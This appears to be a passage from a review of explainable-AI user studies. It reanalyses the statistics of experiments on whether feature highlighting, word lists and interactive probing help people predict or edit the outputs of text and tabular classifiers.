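Arora and colleagues claim test-phase gains for three explanations, but their estimates firmly support only one. For the logistic regression, they write that people who had seen the coefficients lowered the classifier's confidence by 3.0 points more than the control group did, with a p-value below 0.05. In their table of mixed-effects estimates, however, the gain is 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, and is marked as significant only at the 0.1 level. The abstract, as published in 2022, reports the gain without qualification.

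The mismatch probably comes from two different calculations. The figure of 3.0 is the difference between the group averages, 8.9 and 5.9. Judging by the intervals around those averages, this difference is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.02. The mixed-effects estimate is almost the same size but less certain, with a p-value of roughly 0.07. Arora and colleagues chose the mixed-effects model for their analysis, so it seems odd to set it aside for this one result.

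The linear student's highlighting without the cue list has the same problem. They write that it helped people reduce BERT's confidence "both at train and test time", but neither of its two test-phase scores is significant at the 0.1 level. These gains may well be real, and a larger experiment might have confirmed them. But they are two of ten test-phase estimates, and we should expect about one of the ten to pass the 0.1 level by chance even if no explanation works.

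The evidence is much stronger for the combination of highlighting and global cues. Its estimated gain of 18.7 points in flips is about 4.6 standard errors from zero, so it would remain statistically significant after any ordinary correction for making ten comparisons. The result also doesn't depend on the mixed-effects model. The published intervals for the two groups' raw scores are wider than 250 independent attempts per group would give, so they seem to partly account for differences in skill between participants. Even with those intervals, the gap between 31.6% and 12.4% is more than 3.5 standard errors.

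The August 2022 version of the paper also gives simulation accuracies for the logistic regression of 53.1% for the control group and 54.5% for the group with coefficients, which reverses the order in the table of simulation scores above. With these figures, the raw scores and the mixed-effects estimate both slightly favour the coefficients.

### What did the list of words add?

Arora and colleagues compare each explanation only with the control group. But two BERT arms differ only in the list of 40 words, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of what the list contributed. In the test, people who had seen both the list and the highlighting lowered the classifier's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 14.9 for people who had seen only the highlighting, a difference of a little over three standard errors. The flip rates were 31.6% and 21.3%, a difference of just under two standard errors.

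A likely reason is that the list of global cues helps participants choose words to add, which highlighting does little for. Highlighting marks words that are already in the review, so it mainly suggests what to delete or replace. The list includes words that push BERT towards the other class, and participants can add these to almost any review. It also summarises BERT's behaviour on many more reviews than anyone could try by hand.

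Participants went on using the cue words once the list was gone:

| Edits that contained a cue word | Training, list visible | Test, list hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 17.1% | 18.2% |
| Deletions | 21.2% | 17.3% |

So people remembered at least some of the list. It's harder to say how much of their success came from the list, because Arora and colleagues give no matching figures for people who never saw it. If some of the 40 words are common in hotel reviews, the control group must have inserted and deleted them too. The percentages also don't show whether the words people inserted moved the prediction in the direction they wanted. Someone trying to make a fake review look genuine, for example, gains nothing by adding a word BERT associates with fakes.

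Training and test reviews alternated, so participants had usually seen the list of words within the past few minutes and would soon see it again. Some may also have copied it out, since they worked online. The result therefore shows that people can apply a short list of words from recent memory, but a test a day later might have gone differently.

The experiment also had no arm in which people received the list without highlighting. If the list alone would have worked as well, a printed list of 40 words could replace the live highlighting. People didn't get a list for the logistic regression either, although Arora and colleagues could have made one from its coefficients. We therefore can't tell whether the coefficients failed in the test because people can't learn from them or because nobody had collected the most important ones in one place.

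### Did people follow the highlighting?

An explanation may have no effect because people ignored it. Arora and colleagues could check this because they had recorded participants' edits. For each review, they measured what share of the edits fell on the 20% of words with the strongest highlighting. If participants had chosen words at random, that share would have been about 20%.

| Share of edits on the top 20% of highlighted words | First substitution | All substitutions | First deletion | All deletions |
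|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: feature coefficients | 43.0% | 41.8% | 48.5% | 40.4% |
| BERT: LIME | 67.2% | 49.2% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| BERT: integrated gradients | 50.8% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 32.4% |
| BERT: linear student | 47.1% | 42.4% | 42.5% | 33.9% |

Every figure is well above 20%, and the 95% intervals extend no more than seven points either way. Arora and colleagues report a share of about 45% to 55% for first edits in their text, but their table shows a wider range of 42.5% to 67.2%.

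The 20% benchmark is valid only if people without highlighting would edit all words equally often, which they surely wouldn't. The rules steered everyone away from opinions about the hotel and towards incidental details such as who came on the trip. If an explanation highlighted those details, participants would have edited them anyway. The control group is a better benchmark. It worked on the same 20 training reviews, so the researchers could have counted how often its members edited the words that other groups saw highlighted. Still, it would be surprising if participants had picked two-thirds of their first substitutions from LIME's top fifth without the highlighting influencing them.

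People's first edits were most often to highlighted words when the highlighting came from LIME, yet LIME helped them the least. Arora and colleagues also measured how much each edit reduced the classifier's confidence. Edits to highlighted words generally reduced it more than edits to other words, but changing a word highlighted by LIME reduced it less than changing one highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear student. People therefore did act on LIME's highlighting, but the words it highlighted were less useful to change.

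Participants may have noticed this. In the LIME group, highlighted words made up a smaller share of all substitutions than of first substitutions, by 18 percentage points. In the other three groups, the drop was five points or less. We would expect this if participants began with LIME's words, saw the confidence change little, and tried something else. They might also have run out of highlighted words that they could replace without changing the meaning.

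A designer who judged these explanations by how often people acted on them would have ranked LIME first. The test results put it last.

### Did the edited reviews keep their meaning?

Flipping the classifier's output is worth little if the participant did it by changing the review's meaning. Arora and colleagues themselves checked the edits but did not ask independent readers to rate them. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) did ask independent readers in a similar experiment with film reviews, reported in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*.

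Their classifier, a version of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), labelled reviews positive or negative with 93.8% accuracy. They asked 43 crowdworkers to make it misclassify a review only by replacing single words. The screen updated the prediction after every round of changes. It also highlighted each word according to how much the confidence changed when a program replaced that word with one outside the classifier's vocabulary.

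Participants flipped the classifier's prediction for 86% of reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar, but for 48.8% when they had to preserve both. Other crowdworkers rated the sentiment of the edited reviews and judged that only 58% of the flipped ones still expressed the original opinion, so about 28% of all reviews were validly flipped. In one valid flip, the participant changed "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind" and "dullest" to "simplest". The classifier switched to positive, but readers still rated the review 1.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

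An algorithm called TextFooler, which tries synonyms for the most influential words, found better edits than people did. It flipped the classifier's output on 99.4% of the same reviews, and 93% of its flips kept the sentiment. It averaged about 515 queries for each such flip, compared with 10.9 for people.

The problem is probably less severe for hotel reviews. Film-review participants had to fool a sentiment classifier without altering the sentiment, so they had to be most careful with the words that were most effective to change. Whether a hotel review is genuine or fake depends on who wrote it, so participants could make many edits without changing the opinion of the hotel. The global cues create a different risk, though, because adding a word to a review often means adding a detail. If people with the list followed the rules less strictly than the control group did, and the researchers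 missed some of these cases, part of the 19-point gap in flips would come from looser editing. Independent ratings of the edited reviews from both groups would show whether this happened.

Mozes and colleagues were comparing people with algorithms, and all of their participants had highlighting. Without a group that edited film reviews with no highlighting, we can't tell how much of their 48.8% is due to the highlighting. That figure is about four times the test score of the BERT control group in the hotel-review experiment, but the difference could have other causes. Their participants had to complete at least 15 rounds of changes per review, twice the average number of edits in the hotel-review experiment, and most people already know which words make a film review sound positive.

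## Does lowering a model's confidence show that a person understands it?

Lowering a classifier's confidence is only partial evidence that a person understands it. The person may know something true about the classifier, but may also have found the right edit by trial and error. Arora and colleagues defend editing as a measure because it gives people credit for partial knowledge, such as knowing a few influential words without being able to weigh up a whole review.

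### What one known phrase is worth

Suppose a linear classifier adds up the weights of the phrases in a review and labels the review "fake" when the total is above zero. One review has a total of 2.4, so the confidence in "fake" is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.4)), or 91.7%. A participant knows only that one phrase in the review has a weight of 1.1. If the participant deletes that phrase, the total falls to 1.3 and the confidence falls to 78.6%, a drop of 13 percentage points.

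The same participant now has to predict the classifier's output on new reviews. Suppose the phrase occurs in 20% of them, and the total for the other words in a review is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. When the phrase is present, the participant answers "fake" and is right if the other words add up to more than −1.1, which happens 71% of the time. In the remaining reviews the participant can only guess. Overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 54%. The hotel-review experiment would probably have missed a gain of four points over chance.

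The comparison so far is unfair to prediction, because it sets a drop in confidence on one well-chosen review against accuracy on all reviews. If the participant could only delete words, deleting the phrase would lower confidence by only two or three points on average, since most reviews don't contain it. Editing has the advantage mainly because people can also add words. The phrase pushes the classifier towards "fake", so the participant can insert it into reviews labelled genuine. If the rules allow this, confidence falls by about ten points on average, and the label flips for the 21% of reviews whose other words add up to between −1.1 and 0.

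This resembles the result for the group that trained with the global cues, who flipped many more reviews than the control group but predicted no better. However, someone who knew three such phrases, each worth 1.1 and each occurring independently in a fifth of reviews, would predict about 62% correctly, and knowing more words should improve predictions further. The group with the cues had a list of 40 words but scored well below 62%. They may have remembered only a few, or the words may have been rarer or weaker than the invented phrase. They may also have thought of the list as an editing aid and not used it when they guessed.

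### Could people succeed by trial and error?

Participants in the hotel-review experiment saw the classifier's confidence update during the test as well as in training. Someone who knows nothing about the invented classifier could therefore edit the same review by trial and error, starting from a total of 2.4. Suppose each edit is equally likely to raise or lower the total by 0.3, and the person undoes any edit that raises it. After eight edits, about four will have helped, bringing the total to 1.2 and the confidence to 76.9%. That is slightly lower than the confidence reached by the participant who knew the phrase and deleted it. Real participants made nearly as many edits per review, so they could have searched this much.

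A program can flip a classifier's output by searching through many edits. SememePSO, one of the algorithms that Mozes and colleagues compared with people, flipped the output on all 170 film reviews. It needed about 141,000 queries for each flip that preserved the sentiment. If we measured understanding by the share of reviews flipped, this program would get a perfect score.

The control group had the same live feedback and could search just as freely, so feedback alone can't explain why the cue group scored higher. This supports the comparison between groups, but it doesn't show how much knowledge the higher score represents. The list may also have helped by shortening the search, since a participant could try one remembered word after another and keep whichever worked, without remembering which class any of them belonged to.

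Another reason Arora and colleagues give for preferring editing is that its scores differed between their explanations when prediction accuracy did not. That makes editing a sensitive measure, but it may not be measuring understanding. Two groups' scores would also differ if one group typed faster and so tried more edits.

### Is a memorised word list a kind of understanding?

A critic could say that people who insert words from a list are following a recipe without understanding the model. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, a conceptual article from 2023, distinguishes enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something, from comprehension, which is knowing that something is so. Both count as understanding, and both can be shallow or deep. By these definitions, the cues gave people some enabledness, but there was no sign in the experiment that their comprehension had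 grown with it.

The critic's objection also applies to prediction. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that someone can replicate a model's workings without understanding what lies behind them, and cites the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. A person with a calculator and every weight in the logistic regression could predict its output perfectly without knowing why "husband" counts towards "fake".

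The right test seems to depend on what the knowledge is for. A company that wants to know whether people could game its review filter should measure how well they can lower the filter's confidence by editing reviews. A moderator who has to decide when to overrule the filter needs to predict its verdicts, and a high editing score is weak evidence that they can.

Lowering a model's confidence is weak evidence that a person understands it, and how weak depends on whether people who can steer a system can usually predict it too. In *Prediction, Explanation, and Control*, Tikhonov and DeDeo (2023) studied this with a chatbot that replied with one of four emojis. Participants answered with one of two emojis, and the chatbot's next reply depended on its last reply, the participant's answer and chance. After exploring freely, participants had to predict the next reply, work out which input had caused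 an outcome, or choose the input most likely to produce a given reply. When nothing was hidden from them, they coped best with a more complex chatbot on the last of these tasks, control.

In a later experiment, Tikhonov and DeDeo trained people on one of the tasks and tested them on the other two without feedback. People trained on control could also predict and explain, but training on prediction or explanation did not transfer to the other tasks. Osman and Speekenbrink found a similar asymmetry between control and prediction, according to a summary in *Dynamics of decision-making*. These results are encouraging for editing as a measure of understanding because they suggest that learning to control a system can produce more general knowledge of it.

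But the chatbot had only eight combinations of state and input, so anyone who could steer it had learned most of how it worked. A person can steer a text classifier with a handful of the thousands of words it responds to. Older work by Berry and Broadbent, which Tikhonov and DeDeo cite, seems closer to the case of the hotel reviews. People could control and predict a system equally well when it followed an obvious rule, but when the pattern was less obvious, they could still control it but struggled to predict it.

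### What else does success depend on?

Several groups of researchers have asked people to watch a language model's output and write inputs that fool it. The researchers mostly wanted difficult test material and did not set out to measure what the writers understood. But their results show that writing a successful input depends on much besides knowledge of the model.

In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited trivia enthusiasts to write questions for Quizbowl, a competition in which players interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. The writers saw a question-answering system's top five guesses, with the words it relied on highlighted. They tried to make the system answer wrongly, or at least late, while keeping the question answerable for people.

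Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, paid crowdworkers to write questions about a passage that a reading model would get wrong. The models, from weakest to strongest, were BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Challenge AI's Mind*, had crowdworkers write sentences that a sentiment classifier would misclassify. One group started from an empty box. The other started from a sentence that had already fooled the classifier and saw LIME highlighting that updated after each submission.

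| Study | What people wrote | Writers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Sentences for a sentiment classifier | 112 crowdworkers | Average success rates of 38.2% and 37.7% in the two groups |
| Wallace and colleagues | Quiz questions | 115 trivia enthusiasts | A system that no writer had targeted fell from 54.1% to 32.4% accuracy on first-round questions |
| Bartolo and colleagues | Questions about a passage | Screened crowdworkers | Writers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0% |
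| Mozes and colleagues | Word replacements in film reviews | 43 crowdworkers | 48.8% of reviews flipped when people had to preserve meaning and grammar |

These percentages don't show which writers understood the models best, because the tasks, rules and models all differ. Even on a single task, success may have little to do with expertise. Mozes and colleagues repeated their film-review task with academic researchers experienced in language processing, who flipped fewer reviews than the crowdworkers did, though they presumably knew more about how such classifiers work. The researchers may have scored lower because they lacked patience or followed the rules about meaning more strictly.

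Practice also matters. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) reports how often annotators fooled a reading model over successive sessions. Over only four sessions with one annotator, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from 0 to 0.44, 0.50 and 0.61. Sessions with two annotators showed no clear trend. It isn't clear whether the rise with one annotator reflects better knowledge of the model or just more skill at writing awkward questions.

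Random assignment partly addresses this objection. In the hotel-review experiment, good writers were about equally likely to end up in any group, so differences in skill add noise to the comparison without favouring one explanation. The objection is stronger against using one person's score to judge what that person knows.

### Does a success tell us about this model, or about ordinary text?

A writer may lower a model's confidence by producing input that is hard for machines in general. In the first round of the Quizbowl study, Wallace and colleagues had people write questions to fool a system that searches for matching text. The questions were also hard for two neural networks the writers had not targeted. Questions written in the second round to fool one of those networks were hardly a problem for the search system. So some questions exploited weaknesses the systems shared, while others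 exploited narrower ones.

Some successes in fooling a model depend on the particular trained copy. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The new copies correctly answered about 19% of the questions that had fooled the original. Because the researchers had kept only questions that worked, some probably worked by luck. The people who wrote the questions may not have noticed which ones, because lucky and well-planned successes look the same on the screen.

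Edited text can also become unlike the text the model was built to handle. Mozes and colleagues found that, across edits by people and by algorithms, readers rated reviews as less natural when a larger share of the words had been replaced (a correlation of −0.31). This wouldn't matter for the invented linear classifier, which gives a phrase the same weight in any review. But BERT's response to a word depends on the words around it, so someone who changes its prediction on an unnatural review may have learned little about how it treats real ones.

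An edit that works on odd text still reveals something about the model, which is important if people might submit such text on purpose. Rules about meaning and grammar keep most edits acceptable, and researchers can ask independent readers to check the rest. Bartolo and colleagues gave questions to three other people. For 12% to 17% of the questions checked, depending on the model, none of the three gave an answer that matched the writer's. Without this check, the researchers would have counted those questions as fair defeats of the model.

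The writing studies offer little evidence that an explanation matters more than these incidental factors. Wallace and colleagues describe one writer who used the highlighting to find a word worth changing and another who followed it repeatedly, failed and gave up. Neither their study nor that of Mozes and colleagues had a group without highlighting. Fu and colleagues did include one, and the success rates in their two groups were almost equal. The group with LIME and a starting sentence spent about 14% less time on each attempt, which Fu and colleagues attribute to editing being quicker than writing from scratch. The design can't separate the effect of LIME from that of the starting sentence.

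### Tests that would separate knowing from searching

The simplest change would be to score only the first edit. In the invented example, a person who edits at random raises the confidence as often as they lower it, so their first edits would lower it by almost nothing on average. The participant who knows the phrase would lower it by 13 points with their first edit. Arora and colleagues logged individual edits, so they could probably rescore their existing data this way. A new study would have to limit the first edit to one word or phrase, since otherwise people could rewrite half the review before the screen updated.

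A first-edit score penalizes people who like to begin with an experiment. Capping the number of queries would penalize them less. With three queries, the random editor from the example would remove about four points, compared with 15 after eight. Researchers could also let people continue and report the average confidence removed after each query. A group that knew more about the classifier would pull ahead early, while a group that was only more persistent would pull ahead later.

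The most informative test would ask participants to predict how an edit will change the model's confidence. The researchers would have to choose some of the edits, including ones that raise the confidence. If participants judged only their own edits, they could answer "down" every time, because they were trying to lower the confidence.

Asking people to predict the size of the change in confidence, as well as its direction, would show whether they know how the evidence combines. Someone who had only memorised the phrase from the invented example would get the direction right in every review that contained it. To predict how far the confidence would fall, they would also need to judge how close the classifier was to undecided, which depends on the rest of the review.

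## Does probing teach more than a static explanation when the two are compared directly?

Probing taught people more than static explanations in one experiment but apparently not in another. People who could change an applicant's details and watch a model of university admissions respond answered more questions about the model than people who read static explanations. In an earlier experiment with an abstract rule, people who tried their own inputs did no better than people who got no explanation, while two kinds of static explanation helped. Both experiments used small models that take a short table of attributes as input. There seems to be no direct comparison for a text classifier.

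### What is the closest experiment with text?

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat system that answers questions about three text models. One labels turns in a conversation, one answers yes/no questions about a passage, and one detects offensive tweets. Users can ask which words mattered, ask for a reason in plain English, request an edited text that changes the prediction, or submit their own text.

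In the simulation test, six people, four of whom had written the paper, each predicted a model's output on nine texts. For each text, they received up to six types of explanation, one at a time in random order, and stopped when they felt ready to guess. They didn't choose which explanation came next or try their own inputs. Their guesses were right 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of explanation.

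Feldhus and colleagues conclude that people predict a model's behavior more reliably from a dialogue than from a single explanation, but their study had no group that received only a single explanation or a static page. Participants asked for about four explanations before guessing, which shows that they wanted more than one, but not how well they would have done with one.

The high scores may also have a simpler cause. Participants saw explanations of the same text whose label they had to predict, and the paper's sample answers include the label. In one, three insulting words "are most important for the hate speech label". Anyone who saw such an answer could copy the label from it. Hase and Bansal designed their forward test to avoid this leak.

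Arora and colleagues let every participant in the hotel-review study query the model, so the experiment can't show whether probing teaches more than a static explanation. Evidence for that comparison has to come from studies of models that don't read text.

### What happened when both groups saw the same number of examples?

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) held the number of examples constant in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. In their second experiment, a decision tree turned three inputs, called A, B and C, into an output. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether A is above some threshold, in which each answer leads to another test or to an output. Because the inputs were labelled only with letters, participants couldn't use prior knowledge about them, as they could with an income or a hotel review.

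They distinguished five types of question that a user might ask about such a system:

- What did it do?
- Why did it do that?
- Why didn't it do something else?
- What would it do if the inputs were different?
- How can I get it to produce a particular output?

All 158 participants could see what the system did, but they differed in which further question, if any, it answered. Most saw 24 examples that the researchers had picked. The what-if group saw 12 of the researchers' examples and chose the inputs for another 12.

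People who got answers to "why" or "why not" did better on the test afterwards than people who got no explanation. The what-if group, who chose half of their examples themselves instead of being given them all, did not differ reliably from the group with no explanation.

This result does not show that probing is useless. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 32 people, so a modest gain from probing could have gone undetected. Participants also had only 12 queries.

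An invented example shows why 12 queries might be too few for a decision tree. Suppose the tree has three inputs, A, B and C, each a whole number from 1 to 10, so that there are 1,000 combinations. It gives a certain output whenever A is above 5 and C is at most 3. A person who is told those two conditions in answer to "why" learns the output for 150 combinations, while a person who makes a query learns it for one. Finding the threshold for A by repeatedly halving the range takes up to four queries, and finding the threshold for C takes up to four more, so this one branch can take up to eight queries even for someone who already knows that B doesn't matter there.

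### What happened when people could try as many inputs as they liked?

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, placed no limit on the number of queries. Their linear model used 15 attributes, such as test scores and grades, to sort applicants to a master's programme into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. They trained it on 100 invented applicants, whom two of the researchers had rated by hand.

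Their experiment is valuable because it tests every combination of interface (interactive or static) and explanation (with or without). People with the interactive interface could change any attribute and see the decision update, while those with the static one could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants and the model's decisions (20 applicants in the version without further explanation). Half of each group also saw the model's workings in a bar chart, which showed how much each attribute contributed to the total and where the boundaries between the four decisions lay. For a linear model, this chart is an exact feature attribution. A fifth group, the control, saw only a list of the attributes.

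The participants were 199 Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom reported little or no knowledge of algorithms. They answered 12 quiz questions and earned a bonus for correct answers. Five questions asked them to predict a decision or to pick the strongest of three applicants. Four asked which of several changes would most improve an applicant's chances. The other three asked what would happen if an "unnamed attribute" rose, for example from 40 to 70. Cheng and colleagues hid these names so that participants couldn't rely on common sense, such as the assumption that better grades help.

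Cheng and colleagues report their results as regression coefficients. Each group's average score is the control group's score plus that group's coefficient, and the same method gives the average minutes spent.

| Group | Cell of the grid | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: list of attributes | – | 4.63 | 4.8 |
| Static, without workings | A | 5.18 | 5.9 |
| Static, with workings | B | 5.97 | 7.5 |
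| Interactive, without workings | C | 6.94 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with workings | D | 7.50 | 11.9 |

Probing added 1.76 correct answers for people who weren't shown the workings and 1.53 for people who were. Seeing the workings added 0.79 for people with the static interface and 0.56 for people with the interactive one. Each group's difference from the control has a standard error of 0.44 or 0.45. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference between any two of them has about the same standard error. In that case, both gains from probing are more than three standard errors from zero, and both gains from seeing the workings are less than two.

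The paper reports larger effects, 2.06 for interactivity and 1.09 for the workings. Its second regression has a baseline of 4.88, and 2.06 is exactly 6.94 minus that baseline. The baseline lies between the control group's 4.63 and the 5.18 of the static group without workings, which suggests that control participants were counted in that static group. Correcting this still leaves a large effect for probing, but the average gain from the workings falls to about 0.68, only just over two standard errors from zero.

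The static interface without workings did not improve significantly on the control, since its gain of 0.55 is only 1.2 standard errors, although the paper's text states that all four interfaces did.

Cheng and colleagues did not test probing alone against the static explanation, although their data allow the comparison. People who could probe the classifier but not see its workings answered 0.97 more questions correctly, on average, than people who could see its workings but not probe. The difference is a little over two standard errors, so it would probably have been significant at the 5% level. This suggests that probing taught more than the static explanation in this study, but a comparison chosen after the results are known deserves less weight than a planned one.

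When people could already probe, the gain from adding an explanation was 0.56 questions, which is compatible with no effect. The experiment was too small to support a firmer conclusion.

#### Could people look up the answers?

The quiz score measures learning only if participants had to answer from memory. Someone who still had the interactive interface open could enter the details of the applicant in a quiz question and read off the decision.

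The paper is unclear about whether participants could still use the interface while they answered the questions. It says they explored the interface "and then completed a survey", which suggests that they had finished with it. But it also describes the recorded time as time spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions".

Even the best group got more than a third of the answers wrong, so most people can't have been looking everything up. But a minority doing so could explain why the interactive group without workings scored higher than the static group. If a quarter of that interactive group had looked up all 12 answers, and the rest had averaged 5.18 like the static group, the overall average would have been 6.89, close to the actual 6.94. The spread of individual scores would show whether this happened, because it would include a cluster of perfect scores.

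#### What did the extra time buy?

People who could probe spent just over four minutes longer than people with the matching static interface, an increase of 60% to 70%. Cheng and colleagues present this as a trade-off for better comprehension.

The extra time might also explain the better comprehension. Participants could take as long as they liked, and those with the static interface chose to stop sooner. They may have learned all they could from the fixed applicants, or they may have been bored. If they were bored, probing helps partly by keeping people working, which is useful in practice, but a static explanation could do as well if people had a reason to study it for ten minutes.

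The interactive groups could also see many more examples than the static groups. The experiment therefore shows that a what-if tool helped people understand this model, but not whether the benefit came from choosing the inputs.

### Is choosing questions as good as choosing inputs?

Many interactive systems let people choose what to ask, but a program decides which inputs to compare. The income experiment in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared such a system with a written report. The model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and it predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

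Participants first predicted the model's output for ten people with no help. They then worked through ten cases with the model's predictions and explanations, and after each case they predicted the output for a slightly altered version. Finally, they predicted the output for the original ten people again. The static group received a report containing every explanation. The interactive group picked questions from a menu and read the answers in a chat window.

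The menu offered LIME scores, Anchor rules, lists of changes that would switch the prediction, and the range of values for each attribute. It also included a what-if question for each attribute. A typical answer was that changing a person's investment outcome to a major gain would switch the prediction to over $50,000.

The participant chose only the attribute and could not enter a value, change two attributes at once, or make up a person. The static report contained the same answers. The experiment therefore compares two ways of delivering one set of explanations and does not test what people learn by querying the classifier themselves.

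#### How large was the difference?

The interactive group did better on the final test. Mindlin and colleagues compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every interactive participant with every static one and counts how often each side has the higher score, with a tie counting as half for each side. The 53 interactive and 54 static participants form 2,862 pairs. The reported U of 998 is the static side's count, or 35% of the pairs, so a randomly chosen interactive participant outscored a randomly chosen static one about 65% of the time.

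For comparison, the admissions experiment's average gain of 1.65 questions corresponds to about 72%, assuming the groups were about equal in size and the scores were roughly normally distributed. So real query access was associated with the larger advantage, but the models and tests differ too much to attribute the difference to it.

The paper reports a p-value of 0.004, which matches a one-sided test (about 0.0035 by the usual formula). The p-value for the initial test, 0.39, also matches a one-sided calculation. A conventional two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, gives about 0.007, so the evidence is slightly weaker than the reported figure suggests, but the result is still significant.

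The other outcomes are harder to reconcile with a real difference in learning. The groups did not differ reliably in their predictions during the learning phase, when they had just seen the explanations. They also felt they understood the model about equally well and were similarly confident. Perhaps the learning-phase tests were too easy to reveal a difference, because the altered cases resembled the ones people had just studied.

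#### Who was left out?

Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed 107, after excluding those who did not finish, failed the attention checks or worked unusually fast. These exclusion criteria are common, but they removed an unusually large share of the sample, nearly half.

The researchers also excluded some participants because of the reasons they gave in the final test. The researchers had added a meaningless attribute called "Work Life Balance", which the explanations always ranked as least important, and they removed anyone who used it to justify a prediction. They wanted to exclude people who weren't paying attention, but the rule also excluded people who paid attention and failed to learn.

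Excluding people who relied on the meaningless attribute could distort the comparison. The static group was shown the ranking in every report, while people in the interactive group saw it only if they asked. Those who asked few questions were therefore more likely to rely on the meaningless attribute and be excluded, and they had probably also learned the least. Removing them would raise the interactive group's average even if the menu taught people nothing extra.

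The bias might go the other way if people skipped over the ranking in a long report. The paper doesn't break down the exclusions by group or reason. The final groups were nearly equal in size, but they could still have lost different kinds of people. An analysis of everyone who finished the study would be more convincing.

#### Which questions did successful participants ask?

Within the interactive group, people with high final scores asked what-if questions more than any other type. They usually began by asking which attributes mattered most. People with low scores more often started with what-if questions and stopped sooner. Mindlin and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.51 between a person's final score and their use of questions about single attributes.

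Yet both high and low scorers rated the what-if answers as the least useful. If these answers helped, people couldn't tell, much as ratings in Hase and Bansal's study did not correspond to accuracy. Dropping the lowest-rated question from the menu might therefore remove the one that taught people most.

It's also possible that the answers did not help. Participants chose which questions to ask, and a motivated participant would both click on more attributes and think harder about the final test. The groups of high and low scorers are also small, and their definition changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), sorted people by how much they improved between the initial and final tests. The published version sorts them by final score and describes the groups as the top and bottom 15%, with 15 people in each,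 though 15% of 53 is about eight. The earlier version reports no correlation between questions and understanding. These patterns are worth testing in a new experiment, but they don't yet show how people should question a model.

Newer studies of chat interfaces do not settle the question. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), a research-in-progress report, compares a conversational assistant with ready-made questions and answers, and concludes that a gain in objective performance has not yet been shown. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compares an assistant with a dashboard for a heart disease model. Neither was clearly better, but the study had only five participants and was very unlikely to detect a difference.

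### Can people learn as much from inputs and outputs alone?

A static explanation might also fail to beat a good display of examples. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested this with an image classifier. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract block animal that differed mainly in leg position. In the training pictures, colour and block shape were also associated with the kind of animal. Participants had to say whether leg position, colour, block shape, background and posture were each relevant to the classifier. Only the first three were.

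Sixt and colleagues showed three groups the same number of pictures. The baseline group got no explanation, only a grid of 50 pictures sorted into five columns, from those the classifier confidently assigned to one animal to those it confidently assigned to the other. The second group saw counterfactual pictures, in which a program gradually changed an animal until the classifier's output changed. The third group saw concept-based explanations, which highlighted regions that the network treated as similar across pictures.

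Of the 240 people who took part, 192 remained after the researchers excluded those who had copied answers or badly misunderstood the task. The baseline group judged 80.8% of the attributes correctly and the counterfactual group 84.5%, which was not a significant difference. The concept group got about 32% right, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had also excluded more people from the concept group (21 of 80) than from the baseline group (9), so leaving out confused participants probably made the concepts look better, if anything.

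People who saw the explanation did worse than guessing. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, so it didn't show whether colour, shape or legs mattered. More than 80% of this group wrongly judged the background relevant, while people who had only compared pictures got the background right 96% of the time.

The counterfactual pictures helped with two attributes and hurt with a third. Everyone who saw them recognised that the legs mattered, compared with 86% of the baseline group, and 82% noticed that colour mattered, compared with 59%. But the pictures also changed the background very slightly, and some people took this to mean the background mattered, so accuracy on that attribute was 79%, compared with 96% in the baseline group.

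Participants in this experiment could not edit the pictures, so it did not test probing directly. It does show that sensibly sorted inputs, shown with their outputs, can teach as much as a sophisticated explanation. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) describes an exploratory study with a display closer to probing, in which people choose an alternative attribute and the picture, explanation and prediction all update. Repeating Sixt and colleagues' test with such a display would show whether editing adds anything to a well-sorted grid.

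### Why did the experiments give different answers?

Results differ most between the abstract-rules and admissions experiments. In both, some people chose their own inputs and others saw only examples chosen for them, with no further explanation. Probing made no detectable difference in the abstract-rules experiment, but added 1.76 correct answers out of 12 in the admissions experiment.

One difference between the studies is how many examples people saw. Lim and colleagues gave everybody 24, so people who probed could control which examples they saw but didn't see more of them. Cheng and colleagues gave the static group a fixed set and let the interactive group continue indefinitely. Both results would make sense if people benefit from seeing more of a model's behaviour but gain little from choosing which behaviour to see. The admissions result is still relevant to deciding whether to offer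 a what-if tool, because a real tool would rarely stop people after 12 queries. For judging whether people are good at choosing queries, the abstract-rules result is more useful.

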